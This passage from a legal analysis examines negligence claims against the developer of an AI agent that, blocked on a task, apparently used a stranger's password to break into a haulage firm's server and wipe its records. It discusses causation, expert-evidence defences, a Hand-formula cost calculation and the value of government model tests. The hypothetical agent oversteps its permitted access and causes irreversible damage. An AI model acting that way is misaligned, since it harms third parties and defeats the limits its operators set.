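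The taskforce also discusses *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), which concerned workers exposed to asbestos by several employers. Scientists could not show which exposure had caused the disease, so the House of Lords let the workers succeed by proving that each employer had materially increased the risk. The haulage firm could cite the February passage as evidence that AI behaviour is equally hard to explain. This argument is unlikely to work, because English courts have not applied the rule outside personal injury, as A&O Shearman point out, and proving causation is not scientifically impossible if an expert can rerun the agent a thousand times.

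If one of the firm's own employees left the password on the public website, the judge can reduce the firm's damages to reflect its share of the blame. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce as saying that contributory negligence can "reduce but not extinguish liability for harm".

### Expert disagreement as a defence

If the Bolam test applies to AI developers, an official report can help the defence by recording that experts disagree. The developer's expert will say that responsible testers would have passed the agent, but the developer is paying her. If the International AI Safety Report described competent researchers as divided over whether live-internet tests are worth running, that would be neutral evidence that her opinion has respectable support.

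But Bolam protects a practice accepted by responsible professionals, not an opinion about the science. Researchers can disagree about how often agents misuse passwords and still agree that developers should prevent it. For example, the disagreement over loss of control in the 2025 edition is not evidence that any responsible developer would let a database agent log in to strangers' servers.

Bolitho limits the defence further by requiring the expert's opinion to withstand logical analysis as well. The developer's expert says that no available test would reliably have exposed the behaviour. If she is right, the developer's offline tests could not have shown that the agent was safe either, and the developer had more reason to restrict the agent's access. A judge can see without training in machine learning that it is illogical to rely on tests alone for safety while arguing that tests do not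 work.

Clyde & Co describe an example from paragraph 67 of the statement, in which a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is good at finding tumours may be negligent if that decision does not withstand logical analysis. The firm could adapt this example. UK AISI publishes its testing software for anyone to use, so a developer that omitted an obvious test could not blame the lack of a tool, although it would still have had to pay for staff and computing time.

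### The Hand formula and one success in ten

In California the firm would start from a broader duty of care, but the state restricts negligence claims for purely economic loss, so the firm would again argue that the wiped server was damaged property. It might also sue the company that built the underlying model. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that an American court has refused to limit liability to the application developer. The June test would be evidence about the model company's own product.

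A jury would normally decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Support from respectable experts for the developer's testing would not protect it as it might under Bolam, because the jurors could prefer the expert called by the firm suing it. The February passage is easiest to use as evidence that the developer had been warned, because the firm then needs no exception to the hearsay rule.

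American courts sometimes assess care with a formula from another of Learned Hand's barge cases, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. More precisely, the court should compare B with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. English judges weigh the same things without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. The House of Lords held that the club was not negligent, because balls had landed in the road only about six times in 30 years.

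The firm's lawyer may want to use the June result, one success in ten, as P. But ten runs say little about the model's true success rate, even if every run was independent and had the same chance of success. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate *p* at which one or more successes in ten runs would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.0025

The upper end is the rate at which one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

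(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.445

The interval therefore runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If the testers had seen 100 successes in 1,000 runs, it would run from about 8% to 12%. But that would still be the success rate when testers tell the model to attack. Several other things had to happen before the firm lost its records, and the invented figures below show how much they matter:

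| Event in ordinary use | Frequency |
|---|---|
| The agent meets a task it cannot finish by permitted means | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| A stranger's password is within reach | 1 in 50 of those |
| The agent tries to break in | 1 in 20 of those |
| It succeeds and does damage | 1 in 10 of those, as in the test |

Multiplying these gives one damaging break-in per 10 million tasks. If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a year and each break-in costs $400,000, the expected loss is $400,000 a year. A live-internet test with an even chance of preventing the break-ins would save $200,000 on average. If the test costs $60,000, the developer should have run it.

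Suppose the agent tries to break in only once in 2,000 opportunities instead of once in 20. The expected saving falls to $2,000, and the developer was right not to pay for the test. The model's score is 10% in both cases. A list of permitted servers could still be worthwhile if it cost $1,000 and stopped nearly every break-in, since it would save about $4,000 a year.

The 10% figure comes from only ten runs, so even the first calculation is very uncertain. Across the interval, the expected saving ranges from about $5,000 to $890,000. The score may also be the wrong number for the last row. Logging in with a valid password is much easier than attacking a whole network, so the agent might succeed almost every time it tried.

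The firm most needs the figure in the third row, how likely the agent is to break in, but none of its three documents includes it. The firm's expert can estimate it by rerunning the agent. The developer's records of customers' tasks may show how often the agent gets stuck, so the firm should ask for them early.

### Passing a government test

The developer's reply that its model passed a government test is weaker than it sounds, because neither institute certifies systems as safe and so there is no official pass mark. The developer can mean only that officials tested the model and raised no objection, or that the model scored below a level the developer considers dangerous.

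Letting outside experts test a model before release is some evidence of care, because a careful company might well do so. Recorded test results, like compliance with a safety regulation, are usually evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it, though Bloomberg Government calls them a crucial defence in a lawsuit.

How much the test proves depends on what the testers were looking for. If they were checking whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the result has no bearing on whether it would use a stray password. The result would help the developer a lot if the testers gave the model blocked tasks with passwords within reach and it never used one. If specialists looked for the behaviour and did not find it, a reasonable developer might not have known about it, and the developer's own test might have missed it too.

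The number of runs matters here as well. By the same 95% method, ten clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, and a thousand with a rate of up to about 0.4%.

Officials also tested only the model, before the developer added the tools, instructions and permissions that let the agent reach the haulage firm's server. The taskforce would mostly spare foundation model developers from liability for insufficiently tested uses. This suggests that the company selling the finished agent should test it in the conditions where customers will use it, and a government test of the model does not replace that testing.

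A developer that advertises the test takes a further risk. According to Hogan Lovells, English courts often treat a supplier's assurances as implying that it carried out a proper analysis and had reasonable grounds for them. That implication would mainly help the developer's customers, since the haulage firm never relied on the advertising.

Relying on the test may also expose the developer's files, because the firm will ask for everything the testers told the developer, including private reports and drafts. If one of these mentioned that the model used passwords it came across, it would show that the developer knew of the specific danger before it sold the agent, which none of the firm's three documents could prove. The developer's lawyers should read all of its correspondence with the testers before they plead the test as a defence.
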